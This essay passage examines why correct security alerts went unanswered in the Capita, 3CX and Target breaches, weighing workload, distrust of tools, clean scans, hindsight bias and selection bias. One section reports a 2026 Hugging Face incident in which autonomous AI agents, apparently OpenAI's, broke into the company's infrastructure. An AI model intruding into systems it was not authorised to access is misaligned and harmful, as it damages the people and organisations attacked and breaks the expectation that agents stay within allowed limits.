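The ICO also found that the software should have raised the alert to P1 once it identified the malware. Qakbot first appears by name in the timeline at 13:06 on 23 March, a day after the attackers gained the administrator account. A P1 label could still have helped then, because the attackers did not start copying data until six days later. However, Capita missed its response targets at every priority level throughout the six months before the attack, so analysts might have responded late to a P1 alert too.

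Capita disputed that nothing had happened for 58 hours. It said its software immediately stopped the malicious file from running, and that the SOC, which could not disconnect the laptop straight away, opened a ticket to have it removed from the network. The ICO found this hard to reconcile with Capita's earlier answers, and the incident log did not clearly support it. If Capita is right, part of the delay may have come after the SOC asked for the laptop to be removed.

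### 3CX and the clean scan

On 22 March 2023, the day of Capita's alert, the security company SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of a phone and video-call app made by 3CX. SentinelOne's statement in IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator* describes these as behavioural detections, which respond to what a program does and so can catch malware that nobody has seen before. According to its website, 3CX had 600,000 customer companies and 12 million daily users.

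The detections were correct. Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* explains that attackers tied to the North Korean government had broken into 3CX's software build system and added malware to the company's app. Infected machines then contacted servers that the attackers controlled.

Customers discussed the alerts on 3CX's forum for several days. According to Kowatek's rewrite of the Ars Technica article, one early customer concluded that the alert was a false positive and created exceptions so the app could run. On Tuesday 28 March, a member of 3CX's support team replied that 3CX had no control over SentinelOne's software and that customers should ask their security provider about the alerts.

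The next day, CrowdStrike announced an active attack on 3CX's customers, according to Splunk's *Investigating the 3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Compromise*. CrowdStrike had found that the app's network traffic matched an earlier campaign by a North Korean group.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that his company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his email to The Register. He wrote that his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, and considered the alert a false positive because VirusTotal "gave our app the all clear". A second check a few days later gave the same result.

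A clean scan was weak evidence here. Suppose the team had put the chance of a real attack at 10%, and that the scan would pass 99% of harmless apps but also 90% of apps containing new malware. After a clean result, the chance of an attack is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.2%.

The scan barely changed the probability that the app was malicious. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 9.1%, so 9.2% is still just high enough. For an app with millions of users, a miss is surely much more than ten times as bad. The second scan added almost no information unless the antivirus companies had learned to recognise the malware in the meantime. Checking which servers the app was contacting would have been a better test.

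3CX had reasons to mistake the alerts for false positives. Galea noted that false positives are not unusual for this type of app. All the forum reports also concerned one security product, and a faulty detection rule in that product would have generated similar complaints. But customers could not inspect how 3CX built its software, so 3CX was best placed to investigate. Instead, it sent them back to the security vendor and for a week largely left the alert for others to investigate.

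### Target's unexplained alerts

Attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target in late 2013, along with other personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote the main public reconstruction, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), before Target had finished its own forensic examination. The staff relied on media reports and outside experts, so their account of the alerts is second-hand and comes mostly from Bloomberg Businessweek.

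| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Symantec's antivirus software detects malicious behaviour involving a server |
| 30 November | The attackers install malware for moving stolen data, and FireEye's detection software raises an alert about the same server |
| 2–3 December | They update the malware twice, causing more FireEye alerts, and stolen data starts to leave the network |
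| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

FireEye's alerts were reportedly urgent, so low priority probably does not explain the failure to act on them. But at least one had the generic name "malware.binary", which identified a program as malicious without describing what it did. The attackers had also disguised the malware as a legitimate product from BMC, a business software company, so an analyst who looked up the file might have found a familiar name.

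Correlation software could have helped here by combining two alerts into one incident. Products from different companies had flagged the same server within a few days, and the two alerts together would have looked more serious than either alone. How much more serious depends on how many other servers had also set off both products that week, which the Senate staff do not report.

The staff suggest that Target's team may have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. This is conjecture, because the staff had no record of what anyone at Target thought on reading the alert. Target's officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them.

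The way Target set up the software is better evidence of distrust. FireEye could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched this function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on the news site DataBreaches, reports that two experts told Reuters the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same. The function sometimes deleted harmless data, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. That is a sensible reason to leave the decision to a person, but relying on a person leaves no protection if they do not respond.

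The same post mentions a breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms that they took for false positives. The staff may have learned to ignore real alarms after seeing many false ones. Layman and Roden found no clear effect of that kind in their experiment, though their participants judged alerts for minutes rather than years.

### Why nobody acted

The three cases have different causes, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

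| Possible cause | Capita | 3CX | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Unlikely, since no open alert had a higher priority level | No evidence | Unlikely, since the alerts were reportedly urgent |
| Low confidence score | No evidence | No score, but a clean scan from another tool | No evidence |
| Distrust of the tool | No evidence | Yes, by the chief executive's account | Possible |
| Workload | Strong evidence | No evidence | Unknown |
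| Unclear responsibility | Possible, if removing the laptop required a ticket | Yes | Unknown |

These cases count against a simple version of the worry about automation bias, in which people accept whatever the software reports. At 3CX, and probably at Target, people had a correct alarm and took no effective action. A tool can also have too little influence, and in these breaches more deference to the tools would have protected millions of people.

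An alert can go unhandled without anyone having judged it. Nothing in the Capita notice suggests that an analyst considered the first alert on 22 March and decided it was harmless. It was left alone because of the number of analysts the company had chosen to employ and the length of the queue. An analyst who dismisses every alert from a noisy tool has not examined the evidence, and neither has one who accepts every recommendation. Staff at 3CX did look for further evidence, but they got it from another automated tool.

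When nobody has time to investigate an alert, the outcome depends on the default. Capita's alert stayed open and the laptop stayed connected, so the failure looks like disuse. If the SOC had used a tool that recommended closing the alert, the same lone analyst with seven minutes might have closed it, and the failure would have looked like automation bias. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* is low in both cases.

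The ICO criticised Capita for checking and responding to alerts by hand. Software that automatically isolated the laptop at 08:01 would probably have stopped the attack, but each false alarm would also have disconnected an employee who had done nothing wrong. Target had switched off a similar function to avoid that kind of disruption.

### Why a wrong "benign" seldom comes to light

The 3CX case also involved something close to automation bias, because staff accepted a machine's incorrect verdict that a file was clean. The example is imperfect because they had two conflicting machine verdicts and were checking their own company's product, so they accepted the result they would have hoped for. The account also comes from the chief executive, who was defending the company.

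Capita also relied on a clean scan. On 28 March, the laptop came out of quarantine after the employee had removed the malicious file and run an antivirus scan that found nothing. The scan may well have been right about the laptop, but a clean result on one machine could not show that the network was safe, and the attackers had moved beyond the laptop six days earlier. The ICO could not establish whether anyone had checked how far they had spread, as Capita's written procedure required.

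Cases in which an analyst wrongly closed an alert on the software's recommendation would be hard to find even if they were common. An ignored alarm stays in the log with a timestamp, where an investigator can easily find it, but a wrongly closed alert looks like any other closed ticket. An investigation begins only if someone discovers the attack by another route. The investigator then has to trace the attack back to that ticket and work out what the analyst's screen showed at the time, and the SOC may have deleted the relevant records by then.

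Commercial interests also affect which cases become public. A vendor has every reason to publicise a correct alarm from its product and to keep quiet if the product called an intrusion harmless. The victim may want to disclose that mistake, since "the software cleared it" sounds better than "we ignored it", so some cases should emerge as more SOCs adopt tools that issue verdicts. We can learn little about such tools from the Capita and Target breaches, because the software in those accounts raised alarms and did not recommend closing them.

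### An attack that triage software caught

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was using the newer kind of tool when it was breached in July 2026. It reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model triages the company's security data to separate real signals from everyday noise, and correlating those signals revealed the intrusion.

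The software therefore did eventually flag the intrusion. But the attackers had moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face's account omits the time between the first signal and the first human response. The company has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that getting a person's attention had been a weak point, as it was at Capita.

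Hugging Face also had language-model agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had to separate real damage from decoy activity, which could otherwise appear as fact in a machine-written attack story.

### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. Someone who reads the Capita timeline knows that the 08:00 alert preceded the theft of millions of people's data. The analyst on shift would have seen one P2 alert among others. Capita told the ICO that it did not connect the file with Qakbot at the time of detection.

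The ICO concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, a response within one hour, or at least within four, would have contained the attackers. The timing supports this, since the attackers took more than four hours to gain the administrator account. But the finding assumes that an analyst who opened the alert would have recognised the danger and isolated the laptop straight away. Capita's admissions don't resolve this, because the company made them in a settlement that reduced its fine.

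The ICO fined the company and criticised its staffing rather than blaming the nearest operator, which is a common effect of hindsight and the one Elish would have feared. It could do so partly because it had months of data on response times, which showed that the SOC had been slow long before anyone knew there would be a breach.

The Senate staff had no such records. They went through the Target attack stage by stage and suggested steps that could have stopped it, from limiting what the company published about its suppliers to restricting where its servers could send files. Most of these suggestions are sensible, but the staff knew which route the attackers had taken, while Target had to watch every route. The attackers sent out the stolen data during busy shopping hours, presumably to hide it in normal traffic. Even afterwards, experts disagreed about how advanced the malware was. A McAfee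 director called it "absolutely unsophisticated", and a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated".

Selection bias is a separate problem. Breach reports cover attacks that succeeded, so they leave out the alerts that analysts handled well and the far larger number that they ignored without harm. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 high-priority alerts in a year, of which 20 are real attacks, and has time to investigate a random half:

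| | Real attacks | Harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10 | 4,990 |
| Not investigated | 10 | 4,990 |

If analysts ignore 5,000 alerts, and ten of those were for real attacks that became breaches, an inquiry into each breach will find an ignored alert. Ignoring alerts will look disastrous, even though only one ignored alert in 500 was for an attack. If the analysts also caught ten other attacks, those will probably never appear in a public report. The inquiries can show that a correct alert went unanswered, and sometimes why, but not how often that happens or whether disuse is more common than automation bias.

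A SOC could reduce both biases when it reviews its own incidents. For the Capita alert, a reviewer could take every P2 alert that was open on the morning of 22 March, remove any sign of what happened next, and give the set to experienced analysts from elsewhere, with seven minutes for each alert. If most of the analysts chose to isolate the laptop, the danger was visible at the time, but if they passed over this alert as often as the harmless ones, it became obvious only after the breach.
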